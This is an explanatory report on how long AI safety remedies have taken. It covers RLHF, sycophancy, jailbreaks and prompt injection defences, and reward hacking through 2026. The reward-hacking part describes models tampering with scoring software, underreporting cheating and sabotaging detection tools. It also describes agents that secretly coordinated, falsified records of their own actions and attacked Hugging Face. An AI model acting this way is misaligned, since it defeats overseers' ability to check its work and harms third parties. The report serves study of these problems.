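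It also means that slower progress in language models would have delayed this remedy along with the need for it.

### Whether industry would have found it anyway

Christiano thinks somebody would have done RLHF eventually, and that doing it early was useful because researchers could move on to harder problems. Some readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* were less sure it was inevitable. One wrote that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

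Part of the disagreement is about how much RLHF mattered. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had just trained it to imitate good conversations, because it was free, easy to use and based on a much better model than the public had seen. The same reader disagreed and cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had threatened users. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, in which case Bing Chat showed what a product without it looked like. Another reader replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The example can't settle the question, since it is only one product and the commenters were guessing how Microsoft trained it.

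I find it hard to believe that industry would have missed the method for long.

The early start saved time, even though the commercial reward was large and several academic groups were already training language systems on human ratings. Suppose nobody had begun until mid-2020, when GPT-3's faults started to annoy paying customers. If the work had then taken as long as it took from the first language experiments to InstructGPT, the remedy would have arrived around the end of 2022, about nine months later than it did. If it had taken as long as the whole project, which began in 2017, the remedy would have arrived in early 2025. The first date is more plausible because a team starting in 2020 would have had GPT-3 to work with.

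### How feedback can reward flattery

A reward model learns what people prefer when they compare answers, which is not always what is true or good for them. This had already happened in the 2017 project, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task. The team stopped that particular trick by adding thick lines to the scene to help the judges see depth. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that their training gave models an incentive to exploit quirks in how people labelled the text.

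Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an agreeable answer and a blunt one, and people prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. By the formula above, the reward model will score it about 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. Developers hold it back with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and the best the model can do under that penalty is

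new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the model ends up giving the agreeable answer 88% of the time. At 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mild taste among the judges can become a strong habit in the model.

InstructGPT had a related fault in that it could accept a question's false premise. When researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed some of them to unnamed "experts". Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few questions with false premises, and thought that collecting harder examples could greatly reduce the problem.

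The first measurements of sycophancy came soon afterwards. As *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues examined whether five AI assistants matched users' views, gave way on questions of fact and copied users' mistakes. Later tests cover other forms of sycophancy, such as how quickly a model gives in to a persistent user or how much it flatters a user's self-image. Human feedback is probably not the only cause, but training a model to please seems to make sycophancy worse. In April 2026 *Nature* published a paper, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), on how training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

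### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

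OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, explained that the company had given too much weight in training to short-term feedback, such as whether users gave a response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People may well like a flattering answer when they read it but be worse off for it a month later. Willison (2025) found this explanation thin but was much happier with the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

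This is about as fast as a company can respond to a fault, and it supports the hopeful view that firms fix what their customers notice. But OpenAI did not have to invent anything. It restored an earlier version of the model, which was possible because it still had one and the new version had done nothing to prevent a rollback. OpenAI treated withdrawing the new version and fixing the fault as separate tasks. It was still testing fixes, and promised to change its training methods, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let more users test models before release.

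The earlier version also had this problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, cites accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing people's delusions and notes that this had been happening for some time before the April update made it much worse.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In the broadest recent test, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) sent questions about 30 decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. The decisions ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Each model received every question twice, from users leaning in opposite directions. Another AI model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in the model's first reply to each.

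All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and also flattered and agreed with users on average. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. One reply that favours the user may simply be correct, but a model that favours both of two users with opposite leanings is adjusting to its audience. The measure is fairly crude, because the rater found no arguments on either side in about a quarter of the replies and the economists counted those as balanced. Still, the results give no sign that developers have solved the problem.

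The same study suggests that the harm is smaller than many people expect, at least for ordinary decisions. About 1,500 participants each made ten of the decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Although the chatbot favoured their side, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot still passed on useful information and people partly discounted its flattery. When the economists told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the effect shrank but did not reverse.

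The worst stories, though, don't come from short conversations about investments, and an average over 1,500 people would miss a serious effect on a few vulnerable ones. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026 and cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026). According to Conlon and Schwardmann, people who talked to a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the conflict than people whose chatbot was instructed to be the opposite.

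Conlon and Schwardmann also found that customers do not seem to want more flattery. Participants thought the more sycophantic chatbot was slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. The economists think companies may have already settled on roughly the amount of flattery that users enjoy, so users may not want less either. If so, competition will keep sycophancy from growing much, but will also give companies little reason to remove what remains.

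### The dates for both problems

| | Getting models to follow instructions | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| First described | by 2016, as a general problem with objectives | 2022 |
| First bite | 2020, with the sale of access to GPT-3 | April 2025 |
| Serious response | June 2017 | by May 2025 |
| Working remedy | March 2022 | none by December 2026 |
| General use | 2023 | open |
| R | about −3 years | about a week |
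| L | 4 years 9 months | at least 19 months |
| A | about 1 year | unknown |

For instruction-following, R + L + A comes to a little under three years. It would have been nearly six if the same work had started only when GPT-3 went on sale, though a team starting then would probably have worked faster. InstructGPT was a working remedy only for the narrow problem of following instructions. It still made up facts, and in most cases it followed instructions that could do harm.

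The dates for sycophancy are less certain. If the reinforced delusions count as the first bite, the bite came before April 2025 and R is longer than a week. If the 2023 research counts as a serious response, R is about minus two years and L is already at least three years. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update more than two years after researchers had published measurements of sycophancy.

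## Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Developers had about two years' warning of sycophancy but much longer to prepare for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, because researchers found a closely related fault in image classifiers in 2013. Thousands of people have since worked on that fault, and it is still unsolved even though it has a clear definition and a simple test.

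### Small changes to images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, the computer security specialist Carlini (2024) showed a photograph of a cat that a good model labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the same model labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. People had tricked spam filters in a similar way by 2004, but work on modern neural networks dates from the 2013 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Carlini admits that mistaking a cat for guacamole harms nobody, but the worry was that models could fail just as badly where mistakes matter.

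Training adjusts a model's internal values in the direction that reduces its error. An attacker uses the same mathematics to adjust the pixels instead, in the direction that increases the error. This works partly because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but researchers still don't fully understand why models are so easy to fool.

To compare defences, they needed a rule about how much an attacker may change. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, a typical rule is

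|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

Brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the rule allows a change of about 3%. A model passes on a picture only if it correctly labels every permitted x′, and its score is the share of test pictures it passes. A model that fails this test is clearly not secure, even though real attackers have no reason to obey the rule, so passing it looked like a sensible first step.

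Nobody can check every permitted change to a picture. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, is only 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers with three colours per pixel, yet the number of permitted versions of it can have nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers therefore test a model by attacking it. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that picture, while an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attack was weak.

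### Why the defences failed

Most published defences had only survived weak attacks. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write that later tests showed that most were flawed, often using attacks that already existed when the defence was published. They blame researchers' pursuit of better scores without rigorous testing. Some defences added randomness or a step that blocked the attacker's calculation, which hid the direction in which the error grew but did not remove the error. Later testers averaged over the randomness or replaced the blocking step with a smooth approximation, and the attacks worked again.

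Carlini showed how bad this could get using a defence from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When its inventors attacked it, accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which should have alerted them to a problem because an attack should lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

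Progress on the best defenses has also stalled. By 2020, accuracy under a strong standard attack had been rising roughly linearly, and Carlini thought it might reach about 90% by 2024. It then hardly moved for four years. Researchers can sometimes prove that no permitted change to a given picture will fool a model, but the proofs mostly suit small models or need a lot of computation. They also guarantee much less robustness than the models appear to have when attacked.

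By the time of the talk, researchers had written over 9,000 papers on this one problem. Carlini acknowledged that the problem may have been too hard, because the rules let the attacker see the entire model.

### Why language models make it harder

A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers had described prompt injection by 2022. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, could leak a user's data without the user doing anything.

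*Position* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2026) argues that language models have made such problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, so that another decade of work may bring little progress. The paper first appeared in 2025 and reached ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026.

Anyone can see whether an image classifier has labeled a cat as guacamole, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and non-experts have trouble judging whether bomb instructions would produce a working bomb. The 8/255 rule, which limits how much an attacker can change each pixel, has no good equivalent for jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is just as harmful however strange the prompt was. Attackers can write any prompt, and they can also retrain some models.

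The problem is harder to solve in language models partly because text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change a sentence by 3% in the direction that increases the error. This hinders attackers, but it also stops defenders from finding their own models' weaknesses automatically. The best attacks often come from human experts, and defenders end up training their models against the attacks they already know about.

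In evaluations, researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can then get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A fair test also has to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe. Results are hard to reproduce because companies change their systems without announcing it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, as had happened earlier with image defences.

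Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image classifier has to give the right answer in every context, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers. Rando and colleagues reply that people can break a harmful request into harmless questions, so it is not obvious what the model should avoid. They also consider whether the field looks stuck because it has moved from a toy problem to the real one. They would still like more work on small, well-defined problems, where researchers can at least tell whether they have made progress.

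When asked after his talk, Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend than images, because it offers an attacker far fewer choices. But he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, and he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

He warned alignment researchers that they had a harder problem than his field and maybe less time. A model can look aligned in ordinary use and still misbehave when somebody searches for a way to make it. He advised them to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples, and asked them to "please learn from our mistakes". He also thinks the worst case matters even when there is no attacker. If a determined person can't get a model to deceive its user, the model is very unlikely to start doing so by chance.

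Random specks on a photograph of a cat rarely make an image classifier label it guacamole, so a fault that an attacker can find may rarely appear in ordinary use. An alignment method could therefore be useful even if some attacks defeat it. This is less reassuring if the AI system itself is looking for ways around the method.

### What the large developers have achieved

Companies that sell access to language models could not wait for a general solution. Anthropic's approach relies on classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and stop it if it turns to topics such as building a biological weapon. The first version, from 2025, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It checked prompts and answers separately, so attackers could evade it by scattering a request among harmless material or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent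 without the question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this. A detector that uses very little compute monitors the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. When it detects a possible problem, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a second model examines the answer together with the question, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000.

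To test each version, Anthropic had people try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
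|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Reads answers with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The drop in cost is impressive, but the gain in security is less certain than the table suggests, because the last row rests on a single flaw. If the final system had been no better than the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in that many attempts, so finding one is not surprising. No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions, but the testing came to only about 1,700 hours, less than a year of one person's full-time work, and covered one kind of harm. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the testing programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row.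 These are methods that work on most or all of the harmful requests in a given area.

Successful jailbreaks also lower the quality of a model's answers. In one test, a model that normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right got 32% right when the questions and answers were disguised in one way that attackers use, and 49% with another. The gap suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

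Independent testers also report both progress and failure. By the end of 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours. That would discourage a casual user, but probably not someone serious about making a weapon. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

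Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance in November 2026 was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. These chances are low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure while an unskilled one may repeat the same mistake. In a Gray Swan tally, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and only about a quarter of the people succeeded at all.

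Prompt injection is harder to block when it arrives through outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for one of its models, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of those hidden in outside content, a rate at which about three in every hundred hidden attacks would succeed.

### Whether partial protection is a remedy

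Jailbreaks now look much like security flaws in ordinary software, which companies manage without expecting to eliminate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks by how much an attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

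Companies also rely on several layers of defense. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, lists alignment training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. If three layers each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand would get through. The true figure will be worse, because an attacker looks for something that defeats all three together. It helps if the layers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal detector and an external classifier worked better together than two external classifiers, and had less overlap in their errors.

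This may be enough when each failure does limited harm and the developer can learn from it, but it is a poor remedy if one successful attack could kill many people. Rando and colleagues similarly say that models may well be improving in the average case, but they see hardly any progress in the worst case. They also worry that complicated, secretive defences make it harder for outsiders to find the remaining faults. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and has worked on these problems for a decade, seems to have become more hopeful. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes him as pessimistic about defences until recently.

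Even the partial remedy is far from widely used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Two months earlier, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) had found that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at least 98% of the time. One public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so strong safeguards at two companies mostly protect those companies' models. Separate classifiers do even less to protect downloadable models, because users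 can run the models without the classifiers.

The dates depend on what counts as a remedy. Those for jailbreaks are approximate, because users were sharing jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT's release and no single incident marks when they became a practical problem.

| | Small changes to images | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| First described | 2013 | 2022 |
| First bite | no clear case | around the end of 2022 |
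| Serious response | 2014 | 2023 |
| Working remedy | none by December 2026 | partial, from 2025 |
| General use | open | open |
| R | no bite to count from | up to a year |
| L | at least 12 years | about 2 years if partial protection counts, otherwise at least 3 |
| A | unknown | at least a year for partial protection |

If jailbreaks count as a continuation of the image problem, serious work began about eight years before the bite, a head start that few AI safety problems will exceed, and L is at least 12 years for both.

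### What the extra effort bought

The number of papers on adversarial examples grew from a handful to over 9,000 in ten years, but the best scores stopped rising after about seven years. Further progress may depend on serial work that more researchers can't speed up, perhaps a new idea about how models recognise things. Soares expects something similar of alignment.

There are other explanations, though. Much of the effort went into defences that failed for reasons people already understood, so far less useful work was done than the number of papers suggests. Stricter testing from the start might have saved years. The problem may also be unsolvable as researchers posed it, in which case more time would not have helped. The case can't show whether a full solution would take 15 years or 50, or whether one is possible at all.

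Partial protection has improved much more with added money and staff. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team has tested most of the leading developers' models, attributes resistance to jailbreaks to investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Developers therefore can't count on better models being more secure, but they can gain a good deal of protection within months by investing in safeguards.

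Some of that work still has to happen in sequence, because testers have to break one system before developers know what the next one must withstand. Anthropic took about a year to get from its first published classifiers to its January 2026 system. Rounds of that length are manageable if the attacks that prompt them come from paid testers or do little damage. Developers can't rely on this method for failures that would be irreversible the first time they happened.

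## Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure by means its designer did not intend. Unlike a jailbreak, it does not require a person who wants the model to misbehave, because the system finds the weakness itself. Researchers described the problem clearly in 2016. In 2026 it led AI agents at OpenAI to break into another company's computers, and developers still have no reliable remedy.

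### From boat races to coding tests

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others, listed reward hacking among five problems that researchers could already work on. In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper also suggested partial remedies, such as scoring a system in several ways, checking the scoring software for bugs, and setting "tripwires", weaknesses that developers deliberately leave in to see whether the system exploits them.

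The real examples of the time were harmless and often funny. A program that OpenAI trained to play a boat racing game drove in circles collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, also describes a simulated body that was trained to walk but used a bug in the simulator to slide along the ground. Reward hacking can also happen without trial-and-error learning. Models trained to spot pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

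Trial and error does make the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever scores well. The formula that shows how a slight taste for flattery becomes a habit applies here too, with the pass rate as the score. Suppose a model tries a certain exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit passes the test nine times out of ten. With β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, at 0.1, the effect of training depends heavily on how often honest work would have passed:

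| Task | Honest attempts that pass | Exploits that pass | Attempts that use the exploit after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Impossible | 0% | 90% | 99% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a model can look honest on easy tasks and cheat on nearly every hard one, and why it is dangerous to train a model without first checking that the tasks are possible.

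### What METR found in 2025

By 2025 developers were training language models to write software by having them practise on coding problems that a program could score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested such models and described the consequences in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which focuses on OpenAI's o3. When METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and disabled the timing code. On another task it replaced the scoring software with a version that always gave full marks.

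The rate of reward hacking varied widely between tasks. METR caught o3 reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On a different set, where o3 could read the whole scoring program, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, even though testers had a cash incentive to score well. However, they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

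The boat program had no idea what a race was, so nobody could say that it knew it was cheating. That excuse doesn't work for o3. When METR asked whether one of its plans followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. So METR tried just telling it to behave, by adding different instructions to a task on which it often cheated. Rogero gives the results, each from 20 runs:

| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
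|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To solve the task the way its designer probably meant | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With so few runs, a difference of two or three cases between instructions could easily be chance, so the test can't show which wording is best. It is still good evidence that none of them worked well. If an instruction had cut the true rate to 40%, METR would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing 14 or more cases in 20 runs. But this was one model on one task, and METR thought the Alzheimer's story might have seemed contrived to o3.

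METR considered the cheating fairly benign, since the programs usually failed in obvious ways. It worried more about what a model learns from training that rewards cheating. Developers already had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because customers do not want software that only appears to work. Models from several companies still cheated, which METR took as a sign that the problem might not be easy to fix.

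### Measurements in 2026

The exploits became more elaborate over the following year. According to Rogero, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of METR's tasks. Anthropic found that in 18 runs the same model tried to work out which published test it was taking, find the answers online and decode them. It succeeded in two. In June the software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by a later Claude model at a well-known coding test, and judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of the successful ones.

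That month the problem also disrupted METR's time horizon, one of the main measures of AI progress. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. People rely partly on such tests to judge how close AI is to dangerous abilities, so the warning window also becomes harder to estimate.

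*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every model tested. The models had to find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time. On a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

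Ordinary users encounter reward hacking too. The research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for cases where models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection contained a severe case.

It is less clear whether stronger models cheat more. The measurements disagree:

| Measurement | Do stronger models cheat more? |
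|---|---|
| Cursor's review of coding tests | Generally yes, except among OpenAI's GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so that passing means cheating | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| SpecBench, on long coding projects | No, they cheat less |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | No clear trend |

Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the tasks. Another study in Rogero's review found that models that didn't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed test honestly, so its cheating rate may fall until it gets harder tasks. AISI draws the more hopeful conclusion that training methods matter a lot, since capability alone doesn't explain the differences. It also warns that the danger can grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because a more capable model may find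 more damaging exploits that are harder to detect.

In December 2026, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The security company Gray Swan now compares models' tendency to reward hack in its public tracker, according to the German news report *Reward-Hacking* (2026). But METR had warned in June that a sharp drop in this behaviour in future models could make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of cheating is much more convincing if the developer never trained the model against the detector used to measure it.

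### Tests that are harder to exploit

The most direct remedy is to fix the test. Developers can hide the answers, block access to them, or repair the bug that let the model change its score, and sources generally agree that this reduces cheating. METR recommends using a detector to find exploits in training and then repairing the scoring software, rather than penalizing the model when it is caught, because the penalty also teaches the model to avoid detection.

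Fixes only block the reward hacks that developers know about. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked some ways of looking up solutions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. More capable models also find more ways to cheat, and as tasks get longer, it becomes harder for any program to tell good work from work that only looks good. OpenAI has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it trains models on so many tasks that some always remain.

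### What cheating teaches a model

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that learning to cheat on tests can make a model misbehave in other ways. Its researchers gave a model documents describing certain exploits, then trained it on real coding tasks where those exploits worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that software 12% of the time.

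Training on human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. This makes it harder to rely on fixing faults as they appear, because a company that tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The most effective remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it is allowed to use the exploit. The model still cheats, but the cheating leads to much less deception and sabotage in other situations. One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this association. Because the model still cheats, developers can also still see which of their tests are exploitable.

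As Rogero notes, nobody understands well why inoculation works, and later research found weaknesses in it. Some common fixes leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommended inoculation only as one of several safeguards. It also does little to reduce the reward hacking itself, so it would not help a customer whose software doesn't work.

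### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and plans to cheat often appear there. In 2025 METR built a detector for such plans, and OpenAI ran it on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier requests. METR checked the highest-scoring cases by hand and found that the detector had identified real plans to cheat.

In March of that year, OpenAI had published research on penalising a model for reasoning that mentions cheating. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers therefore can't penalise the reasoning if they want to learn anything from it, which rules out one of the easiest ways to train the cheating away.

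Models leave things out of their reasoning even when nobody has trained against that reasoning. One 2026 study found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, so a monitor that relied on explicit rationales would have missed the other 28%. AISI's models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI catches much of this by using an automated monitor and having people read the records, but that takes time and may become less effective as models improve.

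### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what they could do. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and organised projects to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

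Most of the agents that started this had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed the scoring software would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool the software or tamper with it. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had thought they wanted the answers.

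Agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. The reasons they wrote down included helping the group's research and being useful to their peers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and investigators found successful small tests of this in about 7% of the records they examined. The agents were nearly always trying to deceive the scoring software rather than people, but people read the same records.

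The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose what was in scope and could remove confidential details, though they reported no important removals beyond those they noted. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. For those, the main source is the technical report that OpenAI published in August, which shows how many chances the company had to stop the agents earlier:

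| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for others in a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the store, and shut it down |
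| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces it and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Eight weeks passed between the first internal observation and containment. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of such incidents did not realise what the message board meant. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, published by the policy institute IAPS, cites media reports that somebody had warned the company that its training approach could lead to something like this. The hopeful view that firms fix the faults their customers notice does not apply here, because no customer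 could have noticed this fault, and it did OpenAI very little harm until the shared software store broke down.

OpenAI acted faster after another company had been harmed. It deactivated the internal model behind most of the activity and tightened network controls, accepting that this would slow research. It also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to training and testing. Staff should now hear of a serious alert within 30 minutes, and should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Lawsuits and official investigations followed.

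OpenAI also reviewed the models' training. Over the training runs, the models had increasingly cheated and tried to explore and exploit the surrounding computer systems, and they had earned rewards for both. In one case an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate and copied it, and training reinforced the copying. The company now plans to penalise such behaviour throughout training and to set thresholds for stepping in.

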